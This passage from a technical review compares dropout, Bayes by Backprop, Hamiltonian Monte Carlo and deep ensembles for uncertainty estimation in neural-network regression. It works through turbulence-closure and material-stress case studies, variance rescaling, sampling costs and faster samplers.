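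One run per method is too few for any of these comparisons. Djupskås and colleagues trained the same dropout network from 100 random seeds on their simple curve, and the mean squared error averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.16. If two methods are each run on one seed and their errors differ by less than 0.16, the difference may be due to the seeds alone.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on shifted inputs

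The scores so far come from test data much like the training data. On corrupted photographs, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did worse than every other method Izmailov and colleagues tried, and on badly corrupted ones it did worse than a single ordinary network. With the heaviest pixelation, it classified 44% of the images correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary training, although it had been more than five points ahead on clean images. These are classification results, and how far they carry over to regression depends on why Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did worse.

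*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson et al., 2021) traced the failure to input features that never vary in the training data. In a dataset of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, stored as zero. The weight on such a pixel is always multiplied by zero during training, so the data carry no information about it and its posterior is exactly its prior. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes this weight to zero. If a corrupted test image has a grey corner, the ordinary network ignores it, while each network sampled from the posterior multiplies it by a random weight drawn from the prior.

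The argument extends to any linear combination of inputs that is constant in training. For example, if two sensors always give the same reading, the training data cannot determine the difference between their weights. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proved the general version and confirmed that sampled weights matched the prior along directions in which the training images hardly varied.

A single hidden unit shows what this does to a regression. Suppose its output is max(0, x₁ + wx₂), with prior w ~ N(0, 1), and x₂ was zero throughout training. At a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the ordinary network has w = 0 and outputs 1. The Bayesian average is 1.40, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero but leaves positive ones unchanged. If x₂ has no real effect, the ordinary prediction is right and the Bayesian one is off by 0.40. But the standard deviation of the Bayesian output is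 1.49, so its uncertainty band easily includes the correct value. If x₂ does matter, the ordinary network is wrong and gives no uncertainty estimate.

In regression, the same mechanism should therefore harm RMSE more than coverage. A classifier's accuracy does not reflect any benefit from the added spread. Izmailov and colleagues did find some sign that the spread was useful even for images, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's confidence separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones slightly better than a deep ensemble's did. In models that are linear in their weights, including Gaussian process regression, the averaged prediction equals that of the single best fit, so the shift widens the band without moving its centre.

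Dropout avoids this weakness because it only masks weights that ordinary training has already pushed towards zero. A fully converged run of Bayes by Backprop should have the weakness for an input that is always zero in training, because only the KL term acts on that input's weights, and it pulls them back to the prior. Many runs don't show this because they start with tiny spreads and stop early. The weakness also doesn't appear for two sensors that always agree in training, because a mean-field Gaussian treats weights as independent and so cannot be wide along the difference of two weights and narrow along their sum. In both cases, Bayes by Backprop avoids a bad prediction by leaving out uncertainty that the exact posterior contains.

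As a remedy, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose giving the first layer's weights a prior with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the scale and ε is a small constant. Directions in which the inputs never varied get almost no prior variance. This markedly improved accuracy on corrupted images, though in some cases it remained below that of ordinary training. The prior has a drawback for regression. In the hidden-unit example it would hold w near zero, so the band would no longer widen when x₂ changes for the first time. The ordinary prior is therefore the better choice when the band is meant to warn about unfamiliar inputs, and deleting a constant input is appropriate only if it is known not to matter.

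### Two tests on turbulence models

Most evidence on regression with unfamiliar inputs comes from the approximations that need less computation. Two good examples come from fluid engineering, where simulating every eddy in a flow takes too long. Engineers instead add a formula, called a turbulence closure, for the average effect of the eddies, and some now train neural networks to supply it.

Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, trained networks with 963 weights on 80,000 points computed from a known closure formula. The data had no noise, so any uncertainty was epistemic and they could compare it directly with the error. They split the input plane along a boundary where the formula changes form, trained on one side only, and then swapped sides. The miscalibration area in the table is the area between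 actual and nominal coverage, so it can be read as a calibration error.

| Method | RMSE, trained on side 1 | Miscalibration, side 1 | RMSE, trained on side 2 | Miscalibration, side 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.485 | 0.059 | 0.439 |
| Variational inference | 0.028 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.127 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.038 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.116 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.018 | 0.363 | 0.028 | 0.289 |

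Dropout's calibration was close to the worst possible. The spread of its predictions averaged about 0.00001 on the first task, thousands of times smaller than its RMSE. The dropout rate was 0.1% (p = 0.001), so with 40 hidden units, at least one unit dropped out in only about 4% of passes, and nearly all the sampled networks were identical. This result is evidence against that setting more than against dropout in general, though tuning for accuracy on noise-free data tends to select a rate that low.

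The variational network did much better, but its approximate posterior had a full covariance matrix, so its result is not evidence for Bayes by Backprop with independent weights. The Gaussian process had the smallest errors on both tasks but was poorly calibrated. Grogan and colleagues think its uncertainty estimates were too large where its errors were small.

Eidi and colleagues used Bayes by Backprop with independent weights in a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection between units instead of a single weight. On nine UCI-style datasets, its average calibration error was about 0.07, the same as a deep ensemble's and slightly lower than an ordinary Bayesian network's 0.09. Accuracy hardly differed between methods. They then trained the network on accurate simulations of some flows and tested it on held-out parts of the same kinds of flow and on a shape that was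 not in the training data.

| | Same kind of flow | Unseen shape |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.046 | 0.116 |
| Average stated spread | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| Calibration error | 0.072 | 0.319 |
| Sparsification area (0 is perfect) | 0.115 | 0.665 |

On the unseen shape, the error rose by a factor of two and a half, but the stated spread did not rise. If the errors were normally distributed and 2.9 times as large as stated everywhere, the calibration error would be about 0.29, so most of the failure comes from the spread being too small overall. The sparsification area shows that the spread also ranked the errors less accurately. A map of the epistemic part alone showed higher uncertainty where the new shape differed most from the old ones, but the increase was far too small to matter in the total.

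### Rescaling the variance after training

When the spread is wrong by a constant factor, held-out data can correct it without any retraining. Multiply every variance by r², and choose r² to maximise the log-likelihood on M held-out points. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r² = (1/M) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/vᵢ

which is the average squared error in units of the predicted variance. A value of 1 means that the overall size was already right. With 50 points the estimate of r² has a relative error of about 20%, and the points must not be among those used for the final scores. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) mentions numerous methods for recalibrating dropout after training. Choosing the dropout rate by validation log-likelihood does part of the same job.

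This rescaling affects the four models in the first table differently. The model whose spread is a third of the correct value has r² = 9, and rescaling corrects it exactly. The constant spread has r² = 1, so it does not change and remains too wide in region A and too narrow in B. The swapped spreads have r² = 4.6, and rescaling raises their coverage from 74% to 92%. Their log-likelihood rises only to −2.03, still worse than the −1.53 of the constant spread, because the intervals are now much too wide where the errors are small. A common factor never changes the order of the spreads, so the rank correlation and the sparsification area stay the same. Checking one of them before rescaling shows whether rescaling is worthwhile.

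Rescaling the total variance also mixes its epistemic and noise parts. In the example with noise 0.5 and epistemic standard deviation 0.2, an interval built from the epistemic part alone can reach 95% coverage if its variance is multiplied by r² = 7.25. The rescaled variance is no longer epistemic uncertainty, and it would mislead anyone using it to decide where to collect more data. A better form is vᵢ = a × (epistemic variance at xᵢ) + b, with a and b fitted on held-out data so that b accounts for the noise. When noise dominates, though, the data barely determine a.

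If a well-converged Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run needs an r² far from 1 on data like its training data, the noise level or the prior is probably wrong. Changing the model and sampling again is sounder than rescaling the posterior, because a rescaled posterior is no longer the posterior of any stated model.

A correction factor fitted on familiar data is valid only for familiar data. In the test by Eidi and colleagues, the ratio of error to stated spread was about 1.1 on the same kind of flow and 2.9 on the unseen shape, so a factor fitted on the first would barely have corrected the second. Similarly, held-out points from two clusters can't be used to correct dropout's flat band in the gap between them, because they contain no errors from the gap. The held-out set has to include some of the conditions in which people will use the network. If no such data are available, a whole known group,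 such as one flow shape or one range of thicknesses, can be left out of training as a substitute.

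## All three methods on one problem: predicting stress in materials

Yao and colleagues compared the three methods on a curve with a single input. Pasparakis and colleagues ran them on a far larger regression network, which takes a picture of a material's internal structure and predicts the stress at every point in it. Their paper, a 2024 preprint published in *Computer Methods in Applied Mechanics and Engineering* in 2025, concludes that Bayes by Backprop balances computing time, accuracy and reliable uncertainty well, and that dropout's uncertainty depends too much on arbitrary choices. The preprint's numbers support these conclusions less firmly than the wording suggests, mainly because the three methods did not approximate the same posterior.

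### The task and the settings

Engineers usually calculate stress by finite element analysis, which divides a part into small elements and solves the equations of elasticity for all of them together. The first test material was a composite, modelled as a cross-section with 20 stiff fibres in a softer matrix and stretched horizontally by 0.1%. Each simulation needed about 86,000 elements. The network replaces the simulation by predicting the horizontal stress at each pixel from a 128 by 128 pixel image that shows where the fibres are.

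Pasparakis and colleagues simulated 285 random fibre arrangements and mirrored each one across both centre lines, which gave 1,140 images. They trained on 1,000, validated on 100 and tested on 40. All three numbers are multiples of four, so the four versions of each arrangement may have been kept in the same set. If so, the test set has only ten different arrangements.

The simulations have almost no noise, apart from small errors from averaging the stress within each pixel. The epistemic standard deviation (the "spread" in the tables below) should therefore be directly comparable to the prediction error.

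The network is a U-net. Its encoder shrinks an image in stages, its decoder expands it again, and direct connections carry fine detail from the encoder to the decoder. Judging by the layer sizes, the encoder alone has about 1.6 million weights.

| | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Bayes by Backprop | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior on each weight | Variance 0.1, centred on the trained weights | Variance 0.1, centred on zero | None stated |
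| Starting point | Ordinary trained network | New network | Ordinary trained network |
| Main settings | 300 leapfrog steps of 0.0005 per sample | 1,000 epochs, KL weight 0.00000001 | 16 combinations of placement and rate |
| Draws for each prediction | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Training time on one graphics processor | 66.5 hours | About 2 hours | About 2 hours |

The 16 dropout settings combined four rates (1%, 5%, 10% and 20%) with four placements (the innermost one or two layers of either the encoder or the decoder). Hamiltonian Monte Carlo used an assumed noise variance of 0.01 and required 300,000 gradients over the full training set, at about 0.8 seconds each.

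### Results on the fibre composite

The table gives averages over all pixels of the 40 test images. The fourth column is the average absolute difference between a method's spread and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's at the same pixel. The last column is the average spread divided by the mean absolute error, calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Average spread | Difference from HMC's spread | Spread ÷ error (calculated) |
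|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary U-net | 0.456 | none | none | none |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) | 0.386 | 0.169 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.404 | 0.208 | 0.044 | 0.52 |
| Dropout, two encoder layers, 20% | 0.452 | 0.349 | 0.180 | 0.77 |
| Dropout, two encoder layers, 5% | 0.462 | 0.172 | 0.042 | 0.37 |
| Dropout, two decoder layers, 20% | 0.469 | 0.510 | 0.341 | 1.09 |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo made the most accurate predictions, and Bayes by Backprop came within 5% of it. Since each method had one run and about ten distinct test arrangements, that 5% gap could be due to chance. The gap between either of them and dropout is more convincing, because all 16 dropout settings had errors between 0.452 and 0.469.

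The preprint's formula for the average spread takes the square root of the whole average, but the published values fit a plain average. With 1% dropout in the innermost encoder layer, the average spread is 0.0582, which is 0.1111 below Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's. The results table also gives 0.1111 as the average difference between the two, as a plain average would if one spread were smaller than the other at every pixel.

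### What tuning dropout does

The dropout setting with the lowest prediction error is 20% in two encoder layers. Its spread is twice Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's, and the two spreads differ by 0.180 on average, which is more than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's spread. Prediction error is a poor guide here because it varies by only 4% across the 16 settings, while the average spread varies nearly ninefold, from 0.058 to 0.510. Pasparakis and colleagues also picked this setting from its results on the test images, although they had 100 validation images available.

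The same two layers with 5% dropout match Hamiltonian Monte Carlo slightly better than Bayes by Backprop does (0.042 against 0.044). However, finding that dropout setting requires the 66.5-hour Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run, whose results can be used directly instead of dropout's.

The two methods nearly tie, but they also go wrong in different ways. Bayes by Backprop's average spread is 0.039 above Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's, which accounts for most of its 0.044 difference from that method. Its spread is too wide almost everywhere but follows roughly the right pattern. Dropout at 5% has the right average spread but puts the uncertainty in the wrong places. Once the difference in averages is subtracted, the remaining pixel-by-pixel differences have a standard deviation of about 0.039 for Bayes by Backprop and 0.056 for dropout, calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

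Uncertainty maps of one test image agree with this. The uncertainty from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Bayes by Backprop was highest where stress was high and near the edges of the fibres, while dropout's was highest elsewhere. Raising the dropout rate increased dropout's uncertainty without much changing where it was highest, but moving the dropout layers did change this. This is the best support for the criticism that dropout's uncertainty depends on arbitrary choices.

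### The reference is too narrow

If errors are normal with mean zero and the stated spread is correct, the average spread is 1.25 times the mean absolute error. This holds even when the spread varies between pixels, because the ratio of spread to expected absolute error is the same at every pixel.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's ratio is 0.44, so its spread is nearly three times too small on average. If the errors were normal and too large by the same factor everywhere, its 95% intervals would contain about 51% of the true stresses, compared with 58% for Bayes by Backprop and 77% for the most accurate dropout setting. Adding the full standard deviation of the assumed noise, 0.1, to the spread at every pixel would raise Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's ratio only to 0.70, which is still too low.

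Using 20% dropout in two decoder layers gives the most realistic overall spread of all the methods and settings, at 1.09, but it is also the setting furthest from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On this problem, tuning dropout to match actual errors would move it away from the reference posterior, while matching the reference would make its intervals far too narrow.

The likelihood probably contributes to the narrowness. It treats every pixel as an independent observation, so 1,000 images count as 16.4 million outcomes, each with noise of 0.1. But neighbouring pixels have similar errors, and a network that predicts the wrong stress beside one fibre is wrong across a whole patch. Counting the patch as many independent measurements makes the posterior too narrow.

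A ratio of averages cannot show whether the spread is large where the errors are large. The errors vary a lot across the images. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the standard deviation of the absolute errors is about equal to their mean, whereas it would be 0.76 of the mean if the errors came from a single normal distribution. A sparsification curve or a rank correlation would have tested whether pixels with larger spread tend to have larger errors, but the study reports neither.

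### The polycrystal

The second material was a polycrystal made of 20 grains with randomly oriented crystal axes. Here the stress depends on how neighbouring grains are oriented, and the network used filters of 9 by 9 pixels instead of 3 by 3, so each filter had nine times as many weights. Pasparakis and colleagues judged Hamiltonian Monte Carlo infeasible because each gradient took longer to compute and the sampler would have needed many more than 300 leapfrog steps, so they used Bayes by Backprop as the benchmark instead.

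| Method | Mean absolute error | Average spread | Spread ÷ error (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary U-net | 0.0386 | none | none |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.0241 | 0.0231 | 0.96 |
| Dropout, two encoder layers, 20% | 0.0362 | 0.0477 | 1.32 |

Bayes by Backprop was more accurate, cutting the ordinary network's error by 38%, compared with 6% for the most accurate dropout setting. Dropout estimated the size of the uncertainty better, since its 1.32 is closer to 1.25 than Bayes by Backprop's 0.96 is. If the errors were normal, the dropout intervals would cover about 96% of the true stresses and the Bayes by Backprop intervals about 87%.

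A small average spread is a merit only when the errors are equally small. Pasparakis and colleagues count a smaller average spread in favour of Bayes by Backprop, but eight of the 16 dropout settings had a smaller one than Bayes by Backprop did.

### How the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run affects the conclusion

The sampler's prior was centred on weights that ordinary training had already fitted to the same data, so the data were used twice. In the one-weight model with one observation, centring the prior on the best fit moves the posterior mean from 1.6 to 2 and leaves the variance at 0.2. In any linear model with a fixed prior variance, the prior's centre does not affect the posterior's width.

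A U-net is nonlinear, and many sets of weights fit its training data about equally well. A prior centred on one of them penalises the rest, so the samples describe the uncertainty around a single solution. An ordinary prior would probably have given a wider band.

The chain also had no burn-in, on the assumption that the trained weights were already a typical draw from the posterior. They were not, because training moves the weights toward the posterior's peak, and random draws in a million dimensions almost never land near it. Skipping burn-in may still have done little harm. Each trajectory had a length of 300 × 0.0005 = 0.15. For a weight whose posterior is about as wide as its prior (standard deviation 0.32), exact Hamiltonian dynamics give a correlation of 0.89 between successive samples, so the influence of the starting point would fade within a few dozen iterations.

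Because of the same correlation, 1,000 samples of such a weight are equivalent to only about 60 independent ones. The π/2 rule from Izmailov and colleagues would have made the trajectories more than three times as long.

As a convergence check, the study plots the sampled values of two of the network's more than one million weights, from a single chain. Both weights moved freely, but the plots don't show whether the predictions had converged. A chain that had explored only part of the posterior would produce too little spread, which is consistent with the ratio of 0.44.

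This weakens the claim that Bayes by Backprop is good because it resembles Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The pattern of uncertainty is still fairly credible, because Bayes by Backprop started from a new network with a zero-centred prior and found high uncertainty in much the same places as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

### How the other two runs affect it

For Bayes by Backprop, Pasparakis and colleagues chose a KL weight of 0.00000001 to make the two terms of the loss similar in size. The effect of this weight depends on whether the code sums or averages the squared errors. If it sums them over all pixels, as the printed formula implies, the weight amounts to extreme tempering and the uncertainty band should be almost invisible. If it averages them, the correct weight for a noise variance of 0.01 would be 2 × 0.01/16,384,000, or about 0.0000000012. The chosen weight would then be about eight times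 too large and correspond to a noise variance of about 0.08.

The average seems the more likely reading, because the resulting spread was wider than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's. Either way, the two methods assumed different noise levels and different priors, so the difference between their spreads does not measure what the mean-field approximation loses. The study also reports results for only one KL weight, which is weak evidence for the remark that Bayes by Backprop needs little tuning.

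The dropout runs have a more serious problem. Pasparakis and colleagues describe adding dropout layers to their trained network and then sampling, and their results suggest that they did not retrain it. With 1% dropout, the polycrystal error was 0.0384 or 0.0385 for every placement, almost the same as the ordinary network's 0.0386. The spreads are stronger evidence. If the weights are the same at every rate, the spread should grow roughly as √(p/(1 − p)), which is a factor of 5.0 between p = 0.01 and p = 0.2. Across the four placements and two materials, it grew by factors of 4.4 to 4.8. Training separately at each rate would have let the weights adapt to reduce the spread.

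Without such training, the variational argument for dropout does not apply, because the weights were not fitted to the dropout objective. The spread then measures how much a network's output changes when it loses features that were always present during training. The study is therefore evidence against adding dropout to an already trained network, but only weak evidence against Monte Carlo dropout as Gal and Ghahramani defined it.

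The accuracy comparison is also unfair, because Bayes by Backprop was trained with random weights and a KL penalty, which both limit overfitting, while the dropout network used weights from training that minimised squared error alone. This may explain some of the dropout network's 0.05 deficit on the composite. A fair comparison would retrain the U-net at each dropout rate, which is practical because training takes only two hours.

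### A later comparison with matched priors

Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025) improved on the earlier study's design in *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* by giving variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo the same prior and noise level. In one test, they fitted a network with 141 weights to 20 noisy points from a sum of two sine waves, with a gap in the middle of the data. They ran ten chains from random starting points, discarded the first 9,000 of 10,000 samples in each, and removed a few chains that had gone wrong.

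Compared with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the mean-field band was too wide at the data and too narrow in the gap and outside the range. The stress study is consistent with this for test images that resembled the training images, where Bayes by Backprop's spread was 23% above the reference. It did not test unfamiliar arrangements, where the later result suggests that Bayes by Backprop's spread would be below the reference.

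In a smaller test, on a six-weight network that could represent the true curve exactly, variational inference gave the weights standard deviations 6 to 16 times those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The independence assumption cannot explain this because, as in the line model, it never widens an individual weight's distribution when the posterior is nearly normal. Incomplete optimisation is a more likely cause, so a wide band from Bayes by Backprop may be a sign of unfinished training.

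Thiagarajan and colleagues propose a hybrid method that might have been feasible for the polycrystal. It first trains the network with variational inference, then estimates each weight's contribution to the output variance by multiplying the weight's variance by the average squared gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples only the weights that together account for 90% of the total and holds the others at their means. For a network that predicts wall pressure on a cone in hypersonic flow, it sampled 840 of the 16,321 weights. At the same step size, the acceptance rate rose from 55% to 91%.

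However, the ranking uses gradients at the training inputs, so it can miss weights that matter only in a gap in the training data. The hybrid can also be less accurate than variational inference alone. On a fluid equation, using a network with 172,401 weights, its average relative error was 7.5%, compared with 3.8% for variational inference.

Matching the settings was difficult because a comparison at one shared noise level can favour either variational inference or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Thiagarajan and colleagues found that with little data and a large network, variational inference trained best with a small assumed noise level, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo struggled to converge at that level. With a large noise level, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better and variational inference did worse.

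This may partly explain why published rankings disagree. *Understanding the Trade-Offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025) found that variational inference gave better uncertainty estimates overall than Markov chain sampling, the family that includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Ensembles of variational approximations matched the sampler's accuracy with much less computation. In the stress study, too, Bayes by Backprop's stated uncertainty was closer to the actual errors than that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which made the best predictions.

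## Computing cost and how to choose a method

On the stress network, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took 66.5 hours and Bayes by Backprop took about two hours. Most of that difference comes from how many times each method goes through the training data. The table gives the computation for a network of d weights. E is the number of passes over the data in an ordinary training run, usually hundreds or thousands, and T is the number of random draws used for each prediction.

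| Method | Training, in passes over the data | Numbers to store | Network passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | E | d | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | E for each dropout rate tried | d | T |
| Bayes by Backprop | E or more, because the gradients are noisier | 2d | T |
| Deep ensemble of M networks | M × E | M × d | M |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Chains × (burn-in + samples) × leapfrog steps | d for each sample kept | 1 for each sample kept |

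Dropout needs little computation only if the dropout rate is already known. Searching over ten rates takes as much training as a deep ensemble of ten networks, but Concrete Dropout removes the need for this search. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, variational methods such as Bayes by Backprop double the computation needed for training. The IVON optimiser removes most of that overhead.

Storage matters for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo only in large networks. A network with 13 inputs and one layer of 50 hidden units has 751 weights, so a thousand samples take up three megabytes at four bytes per weight. For a network with 11 million weights, 720 samples take up 32 gigabytes. Successive samples are usually correlated, so keeping only every tenth one saves 90% of the space and loses little information.

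### The largest run and a small one

The most expensive published example is the image classifier of Izmailov and colleagues. Their prior variance was 1/5, so the prior standard deviation was 0.447 and the π/2 rule gave a trajectory length of 0.70. At a step size of 0.00001, one trajectory took 70,248 leapfrog steps, each with a gradient over all 40,960 training images. They ran three chains of 50 burn-in and 240 sampling iterations:

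3 × 290 × 70,248 ≈ 61 million passes over the data

In experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took about 60 million passes through the training data, roughly 120,000 times the 500 passes used to train an ordinary network of the same design. Their table of settings gives 50 million, which matches the 720 sampling iterations without the burn-in. Each sample took roughly an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips, so a chain of 290 iterations needed about 12 days. They call the method impractical for most realistic uses and recommend it as a reference for judging others.

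Their regression runs were far smaller. Each used a network with 50 hidden units and a single chain of 100 iterations on one graphics processor. On the Concrete data, with 927 training rows, the prior variance was 1/10 and the step size was again 0.00001. If the trajectory length followed the π/2 rule, each iteration took about 50,000 steps and the run about 5 million gradients. At a millisecond per gradient, that would take about 83 minutes.

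The Naval data needed a step size of 0.0000005, and the same rule then gives 50 million gradients, close to the count for the image classifier. A small network can still need a long run, because the narrowest direction of the posterior limits the step size. At a millisecond per gradient, the Naval run would still finish in 14 hours.

### Faster samplers

Large datasets may not fit in a processor's memory, which makes a full gradient slow or impossible to compute at once. In 2021, Adam Cobb and Brian Jalaian proposed a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that splits the data into batches and processes them in a symmetric order, so the motion stays reversible and the accept test still uses all the data. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, reported that it reduces memory use but found it sensitive to its settings. The method still goes through the whole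 dataset on every step.

Stochastic-gradient samplers use one batch per step. The simplest, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, is ordinary training with random noise added to each update:

w ← w − ε ĝ + √(2ε) × (a standard normal draw)

Here ε is the step size and ĝ is a batch estimate of the gradient of U, the energy surface from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Without an acceptance test, the error in ĝ biases the samples.

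The one-weight model shows by how much. If V is the variance of the error in ĝ and λ is one over the exact posterior variance, the sampler settles at

sampled variance ÷ exact variance = (1 + εV/2) / (1 − ελ/2)

With 1,000 observations at x = 1, noise variance 1 and batches of 100, V is about 9,000 and λ about 1,000. A step size of 0.0001 then gives a variance 53% too large. Cutting the step size to 0.00001 reduces the excess to 5%, but the sampler moves ten times more slowly. In a real network V differs from weight to weight, so a single correction factor can't fix the result.

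On the image classifier, this bias distorted the predictions less than the mean-field assumption did. In the comparison by Izmailov and colleagues, the best stochastic-gradient sampler, which used momentum and a cyclical step size, gave the predictions closest to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The total variation distance was 0.099, against 0.136 for mean-field variational inference.

Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues adapted microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo, which moves the weights at constant speed, uses the gradient only to change direction, and adds small random turns to keep the path from repeating. They first train an ensemble of ordinary networks, then start one chain from each. Each chain takes 50,000 steps of warm-up and tuning and 10,000 of sampling, with two gradients per step, so it always needs 120,000 gradients. The No-U-Turn Sampler, at its default limit of 1,024 gradients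 per sample, needed about 1.1 million for 1,000 samples and 100 warm-up iterations.

The next table gives their results for networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. Both sampling times are in addition to the time needed to train the ensemble.

| Dataset | Training the ensemble (minutes) | No-U-Turn sampling (minutes) | Microcanonical sampling (minutes) | RMSE, ensemble | RMSE, microcanonical |
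|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.62 | 2.25 | 0.84 | 0.309 | 0.206 |
| Bike sharing | 5.67 | 48.29 | 5.40 | 0.251 | 0.236 |
| Concrete | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.77 | 0.304 | 0.250 |
| Energy | 0.39 | 1.11 | 0.75 | 0.120 | 0.034 |
| Protein | 12.37 | 152.85 | 19.50 | 0.742 | 0.702 |
| Yacht | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.081 | 0.033 |

The method was eight or nine times as fast as the No-U-Turn Sampler on the two slowest problems but no faster on the smallest. The paper reports a total time about twice that of the ensemble alone, but its own figures give ratios from 2 on bike sharing to 5 on Yacht. The extra time improved the log-likelihood on test data for all six datasets.

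The method is not exact, because it also omits the accept test. Including the test would require a smaller step size as the number of weights grows. A small enough step keeps the error from omitting it below the sampling noise, so the tuning phase adjusts the step until the simulated energy varies by no more than a set amount. Pooling the chains is a second source of error, because it gives each starting network equal weight, whatever its posterior probability. Good test scores do not rule out errors in the epistemic variance from either source.

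A successor uses mini-batches. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) proves that batch noise doesn't change the method's target distribution if the noise is equally strong in every direction and the steps are very small. In practice, batch noise is stronger for some weights than for others. On a ten-variable normal distribution, unequal noise raised the squared error in the estimated second moments from 0.003 to 0.245, and rescaling each variable by a running estimate of its gradient noise reduced it to 0.038. Some bias remains because the rescaling ignores correlations between the noise in different weights.

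In their regression tests, the rescaled version came close to the full-data sampler when both made the same number of passes over the data. Its RMSE was 0.151 against 0.152 on Airfoil and 0.230 against 0.229 on bike sharing, but it was behind on Energy, at 0.038 against 0.032. Making equal passes saves no computation, so the method is useful when the data are too large for full gradients. When the mini-batch sampler took the same number of steps as the full-data sampler, it made far fewer passes over the data and had a lower log-likelihood on all three datasets. Sommer, Diao and colleagues also ran a version with automatic step-size control on image classifiers of 11 and 22 million weights, where it matched or beat deep ensembles.

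### Dropout in a single pass

Some applications, such as a car estimating distances, leave no time for a hundred passes. Brach, Sick and Dürr (2023), in *Single-Shot Bayesian Approximation for Neural Networks*, replace the random passes of dropout with arithmetic on means and variances. Each unit carries a mean m and a variance v instead of a single activation, and each layer updates both:

- A dropout layer at rate p turns the mean into (1 − p)m and the variance into (1 − p)v + p(1 − p)m².
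- A weight layer gives the next unit a mean of Σ wm plus the bias and a variance of Σ w²v.
- A ReLU layer uses the known formulas for the mean and variance of a normal variable after its negative values become zero.

In the one-weight model with p = 0.1 and a surviving output of 2, these rules give a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.36, the values that many dropout passes would converge to. Each weight layer needs one multiplication for the means and one for the variances, so a prediction takes about as much work as two ordinary passes. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining.

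The rule for weight layers treats the incoming activations as independent. Suppose two hidden units both copy the same dropped input, whose variance is v. Their sum has variance 4v and their difference has variance 0, but the rule gives 2v for both. Brach and colleagues neglect these correlations because, they argue, dropout makes them small in deeper layers. They report results similar to those of sampled dropout. The method can at best match sampled dropout, so if the sampled uncertainty band stays flat across a gap in the training data, the single-pass band will too.

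Bayesian regression on the last layer is often a better use of a single pass. With 50 hidden units and a bias, it requires storing one extra 51 × 51 covariance matrix and adds one small matrix product to each prediction. Foong and colleagues saw its variance rise in a gap between data clusters, but Gillis and Trappenberg point out that it ignores uncertainty in the earlier layers.

### Deep ensembles beside the three methods

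A deep ensemble has no explicit prior or posterior, but its predictions are often closer to the exact Bayesian answer than those of methods designed to approximate it. Izmailov and colleagues measured how far each method's predicted probabilities were from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The last row of the table compares one Hamiltonian chain with the other two.

| Method | Passes over the data | Distance, ordinary images | Distance, corrupted images |
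|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 500 | 0.190 | 0.334 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 800 | 0.136 | 0.245 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 25,000 | 0.115 | 0.220 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 61 million | 0.074 | 0.133 |

The ensemble took about 30 times as much training as the mean-field network, so the table doesn't show whether an ensemble of five would also have been closer. The comparison did not include dropout, and the task was classification.

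Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, compared 13 methods with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small simulated regression problems, but did not include Bayes by Backprop. Deep ensembles gave the predictions closest to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On the first problem, where test and training inputs came from the same range, 95% intervals from the best ensemble setting covered 95% of outcomes, while those from dropout covered 83% to 85% at best. However, that ensemble setting was chosen from ten learning rates for its coverage, and the most accurate ensemble covered only 88%. When test inputs lay outside the training range, the ensembles' intervals were too narrow.

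In *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2020), Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on a much larger regression. Their network predicts the distance at every pixel of a road photograph from the photograph itself and laser distance readings for about 4% of its pixels. They trained it on 18,930 computer-generated images and tested it on 1,000 real ones, so the test data differed from the training data by design. With 1 to 32 networks or dropout passes, the ensemble's uncertainty consistently ranked the errors better than dropout's. Adding networks improved the ensemble's calibration, whereas adding passes made dropout's worse. The dropout rate was 0.5 throughout, and Gustafsson and colleagues concede that careful tuning might close the gap on a particular task.

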